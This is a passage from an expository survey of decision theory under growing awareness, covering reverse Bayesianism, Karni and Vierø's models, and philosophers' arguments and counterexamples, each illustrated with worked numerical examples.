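| Umbrellas make a profit | s1: 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | s2: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Umbrellas make a loss | s3: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | s4: 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.25 |

In general, if δ is the probability of the newly discovered result, each old state keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its old probability. Each new state gets δ times the total old probability of the states that match it on all the other acts. The first part follows from reverse Bayesianism and the second from independence. Neither determines δ, so the trader has to get it from other information, in this case the summer's sales.

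Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the acts. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible that fracking contaminates groundwater independently of whether imported liquefied gas explodes. They think independence is implausible for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is. The trader's stock is more like the second case, because sunshine increases ice cream sales and reduces umbrella sales. If she thinks that nine-tenths of umbrella losses occur on days when ice cream makes a profit, she should assign probability 0.225 to s3 and 0.025 to s4. Her overall probability of a profit on ice cream then rises from 0.6 to 0.675. To work this out, she needs to know the correlation as well as δ.

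Independence after a discovery also restricts beliefs before it. Suppose the trader begins with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four states and learns about raincoats. She gives umbrellas a 0.7 chance of a profit and ice cream 0.6, so under independence both would make a profit with probability 0.42, not 0.4. But the discovery of a new act must leave the probabilities of old states unchanged, so no revision can satisfy both this rule and independence.

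### Expecting the unexpected

In the 2013 theory, the trader never expects more surprises, even after hail surprises her, because she treats each new list of consequences as complete. Karni and Vierø dropped this assumption in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, published as an article in 2017). They added an abstract consequence, x, to the known ones, meaning "none of the above". A state still assigns a consequence to each act, but that consequence can now be x.

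In this model, a state can specify that one act has an unknown result while another has a familiar one. Under the catch-all hypothesis, the trader could not say what any act would yield. Karni and Vierø's example is a patient who can take an established drug or a newly approved one, each of which can succeed, fail or do something nobody has thought of (x). This gives 3² = 9 states, of which four are fully describable and five contain at least one x.

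Karni and Vierø allow acts to yield x, the unknown consequence, only in states that are not fully describable. Nobody can promise to deliver an unknown consequence in a state where nothing unknown occurs, so the patient could not meaningfully rank such a promise. But someone can promise to deliver whatever new consequence turns up, if one does.

As a result, no act yields x in every state, and the usual proof cannot compare x with constant acts. The new proof derives two expected-utility representations, one for acts that yield only known consequences and one for acts that vary only in the incompletely described states. The two overlap, so Karni and Vierø can match the utilities and probabilities in one with those in the other. A further axiom, separability, ensures that the utility of x does not depend on what an act yields in other states. The theorem represents the person's preferences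 by ordinary expected utility with one extra number, u(x), which is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her. An observer can measure u(x) by finding the lottery over known consequences that she would accept in place of x.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the patient and failure 0. The established drug succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and has an unforeseen outcome x with probability 0.1. The expected utilities are 60 for the established drug and 70 + 0.1u(x) for the new one, so she takes the established drug if u(x) is below −100. If she ignored x, she would rescale the new drug's chance of success to 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and take it.

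Her choices can show that she is allowing for the unknown. If she would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one succeeding, but still takes the old one, success and failure alone cannot explain her behaviour.

When the agent learns of a specific new side effect, the fully describable states stay as they were and each of the others splits. For example, "the old drug succeeds and the new one does something unforeseen" becomes two states, one in which the new drug has the identified side effect and one in which its result is still unforeseen. The state in which both drugs do something unforeseen splits into four. In total, nine states become sixteen.

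The theorem for this discovery says that the probabilities of the old describable states keep the same ratios to one another, as in the 2013 model. The probabilities of the old incompletely described states also keep their ratios, with each state's probability now assigned to the event into which it has split. The proof uses a separate consistency axiom for each group of states, and no axiom links the two groups. The 2013 rule for new consequences is the special case in which x always has probability zero.

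The probability of the incompletely described states measures what Karni and Vierø call the person's sense of ignorance. It can move in any direction.

| | Old describable states | Newly describable states | Still unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | | 0.1 |
| After, less ignorance | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| After, same ignorance | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| After, more ignorance | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

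Exploring the Earth left fewer regions to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA showed scientists how much more there was to find. The model allows for both, so it avoids Earman's complaint that the probability reserved for the unknown must shrink with each discovery. An additional axiom about bets on the unforeseen distinguishes the cases in which this probability shrinks, grows or stays the same.

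This freedom weakens choice invariance. Suppose the patient can choose between a ticket that pays if a drug does something not on her original list, which she gives probability 0.1, and one that pays if both drugs fail, which she gives probability 0.08. She prefers the first. After learning of the side effect, she gives it probability 0.02 and anything else unforeseen 0.03. The first ticket now pays with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.08 × 0.95/0.9 ≈ 0.084, so she switches, even though she could describe both tickets beforehand and both ratio rules hold.

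Statisticians had studied a similar problem, in which someone samples animals without knowing how many species there are. Karni and Vierø discuss a rule for it that goes back to Augustus De Morgan. After N observations of t species, the next animal belongs to a new species with probability 1/(N + t + 1), and to a species already seen n times with probability (n + 1)/(N + t + 1). Suppose a naturalist has caught six red beetles and four black ones. For the next beetle, she gives red a probability of 7/13, black 5/13 and a new kind 1/13. If it is green, the probabilities become 7/15 for red, 5/15 for black, 2/15 for green and 1/15 for another new kind, so red and black stay in the ratio 7:5.

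Karni and Vierø objected that such a rule derives the prior from the structure of the sampling problem, so the prior no longer expresses the person's own beliefs. In 2024 Schipper connected the two approaches by characterising beliefs about novel objects through preferences, under subjective expected utility. He assumed partition exchangeability, which roughly means that only the number of times each kind has appeared matters, not the order. He found that De Morgan's rule and the other best-known models of this type satisfy reverse Bayesianism, but that not all exchangeable beliefs do.

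Mixing two models can violate reverse Bayesianism. In Jim Pitman's model, after N observations, the next one belongs to a species already seen n times with probability (n − α)/(N + θ), and the remaining probability goes to new species. Let θ be 1, and suppose a naturalist initially considers α equally likely to be 0 or 1/2. After two red beetles and one black, the next beetle is 25/11 ≈ 2.27 times as likely to be red as black. If the next beetle is green, the ratio rises to 17/7 ≈ 2.43. It rises because the green beetle is evidence for the higher α, which makes new species more likely and rarely seen ones less likely to recur.

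### Discoveries that keep arriving

*Awareness of Unawareness* covers a single discovery. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) allowed discoveries in every period up to a final date. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary tree with four branches at each point would have 4, 16 and 64. The number grows faster in Vierø's model because each discovery adds branches to everything that follows it.

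A person in this position cannot make a complete plan and be sure of keeping to it, because she does not know what she will be aware of when the time comes. Vierø uses three axioms to make the problem manageable:

- She treats all consequences that she cannot yet describe as equally good, whenever she might discover them.
- Discoveries do not change how good she expects the remaining unknowns to be.
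- As she moves forward, she does not change how she ranks known chances against bets on events she could already describe.

The theorem represents her preferences at each date by discounted expected utility, with the same fixed utility for every unknown consequence. Her beliefs follow a ratio rule that covers only events she can describe today. If two such events follow the same later point in the tree, their probability ratio does not change when she moves one period closer to that point. The proof first separates the value of a plan into one term for each point in the tree. It then derives probabilities and utilities at each point and uses the linking axioms to make them consistent across points.

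The result has a recursive form. The agent values a plan today at next period's expected utility plus her discount factor, β, times a forecast of how she will value the rest of the plan. The forecast gives the same fixed utility to anything she may discover in the meantime. When she discovers something, she may abandon her plan, though she will still think it was right given what she knew at the time.

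Vierø describes the second axiom as perhaps the most controversial. Under it, a trader whose stall has just been wrecked by hail expects the next unknown to be no worse than she did before. Vierø argues that the trader can reasonably keep her outlook because she knows nothing about how good undiscovered consequences are. But the hail may be evidence about those consequences, just as someone who knows nothing about an urn's contents usually learns something from the first ball drawn.

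Vierø illustrated the model with the price of an asset. A single consumer owns the asset over four dates and at first knows of only one possible dividend. The asset might be a plant that makes plastic for water bottles. A new technology such as 3D printing could create other uses for it, or someone could find that the plastic contains a toxic component.

The calculation is simplest when the consumer's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1. One period before the end, the price is β times the current dividend. Suppose β is 0.9 and she estimates any unknown dividend at 10. Vierø sets this estimate to zero by convention. If an unforeseen dividend of 15 arrives, the price is 13.5, though she had expected 9 in that event. With any other degree of risk aversion, an early surprise also changes the price she expects on later dates when the dividend returns to its familiar level, because her forecasts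 now include the new dividend.

Prices and forecasts therefore fluctuate more than they would if the consumer had known all the possible dividends from the start. The model has only one consumer, so the extra fluctuation does not depend on disagreement between traders. The result is theoretical, with no estimate of how much real volatility comes from discoveries.

### Unknowns that differ between acts

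In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) then dropped the assumption that all unknowns are alike. Vierø points out that people may expect good surprises from some acts, such as using artificial intelligence in radiology, and bad ones from others, such as using it in warfare. Drug companies look for useful side effects. Sildenafil, for example, was in trials for a different condition when researchers noticed the effect that led to Viagra.

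Ignoring such differences can make a sensible person look irrational. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but a patient associates the first with a pleasant unknown effect and the second with an unpleasant one. She prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that her preferences are contradictory, because she seems to prefer a vaccine to none and also none to a vaccine.

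The observer cannot solve this by adding "pleasant surprise" and "unpleasant surprise" to the list of consequences, because nobody can verify which one the person had in mind or settle a bet on it. Vierø keeps a single x in the description and lets its utility depend on both the act and the state. The earlier theory required indifference between any two acts with the same description, but Vierø requires it only when both acts yield only known consequences. The proof uses bets with known consequences to find the person's probabilities and utilities, then covers the other acts with a theorem by Costis Skiadas, who treats acts as labels.

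Suppose two acts have identical descriptions and yield x in only one state. If the patient strictly prefers one of them, she must have at least two unknowns in mind. The test cannot show how many, because a middling unknown is equivalent to some mixture of a good one and a bad one. The theorem applies to one level of awareness, so it does not involve reverse Bayesianism. One drawback of its flexibility is that an observer who knows how a patient feels about the unknown effects of one vaccine cannot infer how she feels about those of another.

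### What counts as a state

Chambers and Hayashi proved in 2018 that a new consequence can reverse any choice among feasible acts. Their proof concerns the practice, common to all these models, of building states from acts and consequences. The reversals are possible because the person can divide probability among the added states as she likes.

Suppose the trader values a profit at 1 and a loss at 0, and starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for her four states. She stocks umbrellas because they make a profit with probability 0.7, compared with 0.6 for ice cream. She then gives hail a probability of 0.2. If she puts all of it on the state in which hail wrecks the ice cream stall but umbrellas make a profit, she still stocks umbrellas. If she puts all of it on the state in which hail wrecks the umbrella stall but ice cream makes a profit, she switches to ice cream. Her old states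 keep the ratio 4:3:2:1 in both cases, so an observer who sees only what she stocks can never show that she violated the theory.

Schipper replies that the problem lies in the state space, not in the rule for beliefs. If the states are kinds of weather, the tickets on cloud and rain are ordinary options that someone could sell her, and reverse Bayesianism predicts which she will choose. Schipper thereby defends the rule but concedes that the 2013 theory has few implications for choices among the acts used to construct its states.

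Other theorists had taken the state spaces as given. In 2012 Takashi Hayashi asked how beliefs about a smaller state space should extend to a larger one. Franz Dietrich's 2018 generalisation of Savage's theorem allows a person's awareness of states, outcomes or both to become finer or more complete. Karni and Vierø use lotteries with known chances to measure beliefs, whereas Dietrich, like Savage, uses events and assumes that enough of them keep the same probability as awareness changes.

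Dietrich's axioms imply that the utilities of unaffected outcomes change at most in their zero and unit, and that the probabilities of unaffected events keep the same ratios to one another. The probability rule closely resembles reverse Bayesianism but is weaker for a refinement. When rain splits into windy and calm rain, the probabilities of sun and cloud must stay in the ratio 5:3, but the rule alone allows the total probability of rain to rise, as it can in Ahn and Ergin's model. Karni and Vierø's projection consistency rules out such a rise.

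By 2026 researchers were also asking how to revise beliefs after a discovery in causal models, which represent what causes what. Here too the answer depends on what the states describe. Suppose a patient knows that 80 per cent of people who took a drug recovered, against 40 per cent of an equal number who did not, and concludes that the drug works. She then thinks for the first time about how ill the people in each group were. Perhaps 90 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe ones recover with or without the drug, and five-sixths of those who took it were mild cases, against one-sixth of the others. These figures fit the records exactly, but they imply that the drug has no effect and that her chance of recovery is 60 per cent either way.

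If her states describe what happened to past patients, she has kept all her old probabilities and still has reason to change her decision. Karni and Vierø's states describe what would happen under each act, so she had given "I recover if I take it" a probability of 0.8 and "I recover if I don't" 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep both numbers when she merely becomes aware of severity. She can change both to 0.6 only by treating severity as the likely explanation of the records, which is a new judgement about possibilities she could already describe.

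## Philosophers' arguments for keeping beliefs and choices fixed

Karni and Vierø's theorems show what follows if a person's old choices stay the same after a discovery, but they don't show that a rational person's old choices must stay the same. Some philosophers have defended reverse Bayesianism by arguing that beliefs should change no more than a discovery requires. Others have looked for stronger support in the arguments for conditioning on evidence, which try to show that people who revise their beliefs in any other way lose money or accuracy.

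### Changing no more than a discovery requires

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate their "open-minded Bayesianism" with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She thinks the kitchen is equally likely to be careful, with a 1 per cent chance of infection in each dish, or careless, with a 20 per cent chance. All five tests are positive. This result has probability 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if it is careless, so she becomes almost certain that it is careless. But the result was very unlikely either way, which prompts her to think that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive.

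In this model the inspector always had a catch-all hypothesis with an unspecified probability, and the probabilities she could state were conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. When she thinks of contamination, she takes it out of the catch-all and asks what probability she should have given it before the tests. If she settles on one third, the same as for each of the others, contamination now has a probability of about 0.9997 and a careless kitchen about 0.0003. A careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one.

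The old hypotheses therefore keep their ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism. Wenmackers and Romeijn also offer a way to calculate the probability of the new possibility, which Karni and Vierø's theorems do not determine. They defend preserving the ratios by analogy with conditioning. Conditioning removes possibilities and preserves the proportions among those that remain, so a rule for adding possibilities should preserve the old proportions too. The analogy makes the rule natural for a Bayesian but would not persuade someone who doubts that the old proportions are still right.

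Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their approach tells the inspector what to believe only on the supposition that the truth is on her current list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) adds that she loses a guarantee that ordinary Bayesians have, that their predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis if it was on their list. The guarantee can fail because she might keep adding false hypotheses forever, each devised to fit the data so far and therefore starting with a high probability. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by not letting old data raise the probability of a new hypothesis. But then the five positive tests would not raise the probability of contamination above its initial one third, and Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their model so that old evidence could support a new theory.

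In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed a conservative rule that needs no catch-all. Under this rule, as in Karni and Vierø's results, a refinement leaves the old probabilities unchanged, and an expansion leaves them unchanged conditional on the old state space.

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, defends the rule with the example of a horse race. Suppose a gambler thinks that only two horses can enter, and after careful study gives Speedy a 0.7 probability of winning and Steady 0.3. She then hears that a third horse, which she knows nothing about, is running. If she gives it 0.2, the rule requires 0.56 for Speedy and 0.24 for Steady. If she had instead noticed that Speedy could win narrowly or easily, the probabilities of those two cases would add up to the original 0.7.

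Bradley appeals to three principles. The gambler's new beliefs must include the new possibility, they must be consistent, and she must not revise any belief without a reason. Many sets of probabilities meet the first two, so the argument depends on the third. It also needs the premise that merely hearing of a third horse gives her no reason to change her view of the other two. If Steady runs badly in a crowded field, the premise is false. Bradley would then say that the gambler has gained information as well as awareness, and that any resulting change of view belongs to a later step. This protects the rule from many counterexamples, but it also makes the rule less useful as advice, because the gambler may have taken both steps by the time she bets.

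Bradley accepts an objection from Anna Mahtani that the rule cannot preserve the ratios of all old propositions, since "Steady wins" and "Speedy loses" were equivalent in a two-horse race and no longer are. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes that we need an account of how the old propositions fit into the new state space before we can state a rule for beliefs. Romanovskiy claims that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but describes the smallest change that a discovery requires, so it can serve as one part of a general procedure for revising beliefs.

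### Arguments borrowed from conditioning

Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, took three pairs of arguments for conditioning on evidence and applied them to awareness growth. In each pair, the standard for judging beliefs is the choices they lead to in one argument and their accuracy in the other. Accuracy means how close the beliefs come to giving truths a probability of 1 and falsehoods a probability of 0.

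| Premise, in both versions | What follows for awareness growth | Compared with reverse Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to revise your beliefs in the way that has the highest expected value by your present beliefs | No constraint | Weaker |
| Avoid any combination of beliefs and plans that is certain to do worse than an alternative | Your present probabilities must be an average of those you might adopt | Weaker |
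| Adopt the new beliefs with the highest expected value by your old beliefs, ignoring states that the evidence rules out | Refinement: keep all old probabilities. Expansion: no constraint | The same for a refinement, weaker for an expansion |

Peter Brown gave the argument from the best plan in 1976, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave its accuracy version in 2006. Suppose the street trader is waiting for a weather forecast. She can list the possible forecasts, plan what to believe after each, and calculate the plan's expected value, because each state in the model determines which forecast she will hear. But none of her states specifies whether someone will mention hail, so a plan for responding to discoveries has no expected value for her. An observer could calculate one by extending her probabilities to cover possible discoveries. Any such extension would favour keeping all the old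 probabilities, but Pettigrew objects that this argument assumes its conclusion, since it allows only standpoints that already agree with her old beliefs.

The argument from certain loss comes from David Lewis, and R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew developed the accuracy version. The requirement that planned probabilities average out to the present one allows strange plans. Suppose someone thinks her friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. She plans to lower her probability for the left to 5/12 if she comes to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she instead comes to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. She has no reason for either change, but the plan is acceptable because the two probabilities average out to 1/2. If we judge her by plans she might have had, without asking which one she did have, the requirement excludes nothing,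 because for any revision she makes we can imagine another that would have balanced it.

Only the third pair, which Pettigrew bases on work by J. Dmitri Gallow, gives a definite answer. When rain splits into windy and calm rain, the trader has learned nothing that rules out a state. On the usual measures of accuracy, her old probabilities for sun, cloud and rain have the highest expected accuracy when she calculates it using those same probabilities, so she should keep them. When she discovers hail, however, she learns that her old list of states was not exhaustive, and she cannot use it to calculate the expected accuracy of her new beliefs. None of the six arguments therefore supports preserving ratios after an expansion. The importance of this result depends largely on which discoveries count as expansions, and de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends a "refinement view" on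 which orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth without amendment.

Pettigrew thinks that requiring people to keep all their old probabilities is too strict, even for refinements. Suppose a person knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives probability 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as she would have done had she known of them from the start, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal to 1/2. This example depends on the fact that she divided her probability evenly out of ignorance. A trader who based her probability for rain on years of weather records would not have that reason to raise it when she first thought of wind.

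Pettigrew argues that Gallow's argument uses old beliefs to evaluate new ones, so it applies only to someone who still trusts the old ones. A discovery can destroy that trust, usually in a limited area. Someone who first hears that Jan might be a leftist may reconsider her beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about what she had for breakfast or how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew holds that no norm determines when a person should stop trusting her old beliefs. The rule therefore forbids little, because anyone who breaks it can reply that she no longer trusted her old beliefs.

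One might argue from accuracy that a person should not change her beliefs without learning anything. Suppose her probability for rain moves from 0.4 to 0.6 in this way. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, her total over the two times is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Had she stayed at 0.5 throughout, it would have been 0.5. Pettigrew replies that she can no longer do this when she reconsiders, because she has already held 0.4. She can only keep 0.4 or change it. Keeping it gives a total of 0.72 if it rains and 0.32 if it does not, so neither keeping 0.4 nor moving to 0.6 is better in both cases.

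### Betting against someone who is unaware

Betting arguments do show that a person must change something after discovering a new possibility. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone assigns probability 1/3 to each of three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She will therefore pay £1 for a ticket that returns £3 if Jan is a liberal, and the same for a ticket on each of the other two positions. Then she realises that Jan might be a leftist.

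| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative | Leftist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the three tickets | £3 | £3 | £3 | £3 |
| Amount returned | £3 | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| Net result | £0 | £0 | £0 | −£3 |

She can lose but cannot gain. This is less damning than a certain loss, but it gives her a reason to lower her old probabilities. If she reduces each to 1/4, she will pay at most 75p per ticket, or £2.25 in total. She then gains 75p unless Jan is a leftist. But she would be just as safe with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, because the most she would pay is £1.50, 60p and 15p, which also adds up to £2.25. The argument requires the old probabilities to add up to less than before, but it doesn't require their ratios to stay the same.

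To defend the ratios, we would need a way to profit from someone who changes them. Before she hears of hail, the trader who takes all of hail's probability from rain values the rain ticket at 3.6 and the cloud ticket at 3. Her neighbour gives her the cloud ticket and offers to exchange it for the rain ticket for a fee of 0.5, which she accepts. The neighbour then mentions hail. The rain ticket is now worth only 1.8 to her, so she pays another 1 to get the cloud ticket back. She has paid 1.5 to end up with the ticket she started with.

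This resembles the usual argument against people who do not condition on evidence, but in that argument the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything the customer doesn't. Here the neighbour knows about hail and the trader does not, and losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. The neighbour also has to predict that the trader will take hail's probability from rain. If the trader took it from cloud instead, she would keep the rain ticket.

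She also cannot protect herself beforehand. Before a forecast, she can consider each possible announcement and check that her planned response fits the bets she is making now. But she cannot plan a response to hail without thinking of hail, and by then she has already made the discovery. For the same reason, she could not have understood a ticket with a clause about hail. Pettigrew suggests treating her plan as a disposition, which she can have without knowing what would trigger it, or as a device for judging her response afterwards. Either approach makes sense of the plan, but she still cannot examine and correct it beforehand.

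### When avoiding exploitation costs too much

A problem from research on advanced AI shows that remaining exploitable can be reasonable. AI systems that can predict one another may gain by committing early, before they have thought of everything relevant. An "updateless" agent does this by choosing the policy that is best according to its initial beliefs and following that policy whatever it learns. The question is what such an agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that its initial beliefs left out.

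The same question arises for two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge. The first driver acts first and can predict the second driver's policy perfectly. The second driver gets a utility of 0 if she drives on after the first gives way, −1 if she gives way after the first drives on, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy seems to be to drive on whatever the first driver does, because the first driver will foresee this and give way.

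But the first driver goes ahead, and it occurs to her that some drivers never give way. An "open-minded" updateless agent now asks what probability she should have given such drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Suppose her answer is 0.2.

| Policy after the other driver goes ahead | Ordinary driver (0.8) | Driver who never gives way (0.2) | Expected utility |
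|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Give way | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should give way. Yet an ordinary driver who foresees this will go ahead in order to bring the stubborn type to her attention, and she will get −1 where a more rigid person would have got 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise any policy when revising it would let others exploit her. But refusing lowers her expected utility, by her own improved estimate, from −1 to −2. No policy here is both best by her revised initial beliefs and safe from exploitation.

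Choice invariance allows her to change her policy, because her options have different consequences if the other driver never gives way. A ban on exploitable revisions would therefore be stricter than choice invariance. Anyone who defends reverse Bayesianism by appealing to exploitation has to explain why exploitation is a decisive objection when the trader swaps tickets but not when the driver gives way.

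### Awareness Reflection

Exploitation arguments work better when a person expects to discover something, even if she cannot say what. Steele and Stefánsson propose a norm for this situation called Awareness Reflection. If a person expects only to become more aware, her present probability for any event should equal the average of the probabilities she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She should defer to her later self because that self will be just as rational and informed, and more aware. The norm does not apply if she expects the discovery to come with something that distorts her judgement, such as a mind-altering drug.

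Suppose a person planning a day at the beach thinks there may be some kind of weather she has overlooked. She gives probability 0.5 to the prediction that, once she identifies it, her probability for sun will be 0.4. But her present probability for sun, on the supposition that this prediction comes true, is 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson's betting argument applies to her as follows. A bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

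- For £30, a ticket that pays £100 if her later probability for sun is 0.4 and the day is sunny.
- For £30, a ticket that pays £60 if her later probability is anything else.
- For £10, a ticket that pays £20 if her later probability is 0.4.

If her later probability is not 0.4, she has spent £70 and receives £60. If it is 0.4, she receives £20, and the bookmaker offers her another £40 for a promise to pay £100 if it is sunny. She accepts, because she now considers that price fair too. Her first ticket covers what she owes if it is sunny, so she again receives £60 in total. She loses £10 in every case.

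The bets all concern sun and the agent's own future opinion of it, which she can already describe. The bookmaker therefore does not need to know what weather she has overlooked, and she could have noticed the problem herself. However, the argument assumes that she can assign probabilities to her possible future opinions. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this is far from self-evident, and they offer a weaker norm for people who cannot.

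Steele and Stefánsson argue similarly that a person should not predict that greater awareness alone will reverse her preference between two options. If she prefers the beach now but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she identifies the weather possibility she is missing, she should be willing to pay now to stop her more aware self from staying at home. They contrast her with a father who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, so that he cannot later act on a wish for another child. He may be reasonable, because his later self will remember less vividly what small children are like.

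Both norms concern what a person now expects, whereas choice invariance concerns what she chooses before and after a discovery. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a person gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each and the unidentified weather 0.2. She expects that once she identifies it, she will give either 0.6 to sun and 0.2 to cloud or the reverse, and she considers the two outcomes equally likely. Her expected probabilities for sun and cloud are still 0.4 each, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, though she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism.

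Her choices can change as well. Offered a ticket that pays 10 in sun or one that pays 12 in cloud, she now prefers the cloud ticket, because its expected value is 4.8 and the sun ticket's is 4. If her probability for sun rises to 0.6, she will switch to the sun ticket, by 6 to 2.4. If it falls to 0.2, she will keep the cloud ticket, by 7.2 to 2. On average she still expects the cloud ticket to be worth more, so she also satisfies the norm about preferences, yet she has an even chance of violating choice invariance. Anyone who plans to follow reverse Bayesianism satisfies Awareness Reflection, but the converse does not hold. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that their betting argument supports only Awareness Reflection, the weaker norm.

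## When a discovery is also evidence

The trader learned nothing about cloud or rain from the neighbour's remark about hail, but other discoveries are evidence about old propositions. Steele and Stefánsson describe three in which a sensible person changes the old ratios, and conclude that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, adds two cases against Bradley's version of the rule, which covers every old proposition. How strongly these cases count against the rule depends on why the ratios change.

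### A party, a theory and a film

A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair, and are not just warm friends or acquaintances. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, a possibility that had not occurred to him. Steele and Stefánsson give no probabilities, but his might be as follows.

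| | Affair | Warm friends | Acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After, no party | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After, planning a party | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After, total | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

He used to think an affair more than eleven times as likely as warm friendship, and now he thinks it the less likely of the two. The ratio changes because "they are warm friends" can be true in a way he had not considered, which also explains the visit. If he became certain that there was no party, he would return to his old probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The case is therefore consistent with Karni and Vierø's theorem for new consequences, which concerns only the old states. It refutes the broader rule that the ratio of any two old propositions must stay the same.

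An example from physics has the same structure but adds learning from evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never entertained special relativity, which implies that the speed is constant. Suppose they gave a constant speed a probability of 0.1 and a varying speed 0.9. If they give the theory 0.4 on hearing of it and shrink their old probabilities in proportion, a constant speed gets 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and a varying speed 0.54. If experiments later persuade them to give relativity 0.95, a constant speed gets 0.955 and a varying speed 0.045. The first change occurs because they now know of another way the speed could be constant. The second is a response to evidence, which reverse Bayesianism does not cover.

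The film case is harder to explain away. A woman is deciding whether to go to her local cinema, where tonight's film will be in French or German. She thinks it equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that the language could be simple or difficult, which matters because her French and German are poor. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. Her new probabilities might be these.

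| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple language | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Difficult language | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Her probability for a thriller has risen from 0.5 to 0.62. The discovery is a refinement, so neither genre has gained any new states, and the change violates both Karni and Vierø's rule and Bradley's. The change can also reverse a choice. Suppose she is offered either a ticket that pays 10 for a thriller or one that pays 12 for a comedy. Before the discovery she would have taken the comedy ticket, with an expected payoff of 6 against 5. Now she takes the thriller ticket, with an expected payoff of 6.2 against 4.56. She has learned nothing new about the cinema, but the ratio of the two probabilities changes because the new concept lets her apply what she already believed about the owner.

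One could object that she should have expected a thriller all along, and is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have made the inference, because she had never considered that a film's language can make it difficult. This seems right, since she lacked one of the two concepts she needed to connect. If she had already had both, failing to connect them might have been careless.

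### Mahtani's tenant and coin

A visitor is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and gives probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so she also gives probability 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

If the ratios of all old propositions must stay the same, "a tenant" and "Bob" must remain equally likely, so the other tenant gets probability 0. Limiting the rule to propositions that exclude each other does not help. The landlord and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so each gets 0.5. Bob must also remain as likely as the landlord, so he gets 0.5 and the other tenant again gets 0. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let "a tenant" become more likely.

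In Mahtani's other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. A spectator believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives probability 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Here she should keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and divide the lion's 0.5 between the lion and Stonehenge.

| Flat | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
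|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | | 0.2 | Stonehenge | | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in Bradley's horse race, some probability ratio must change because two old propositions are no longer equivalent. The two cases have the same initial probabilities and the same logical relations before and after the discovery, yet the sensible responses differ. A rule that uses only these probabilities and relations therefore cannot give the right answer in both cases.

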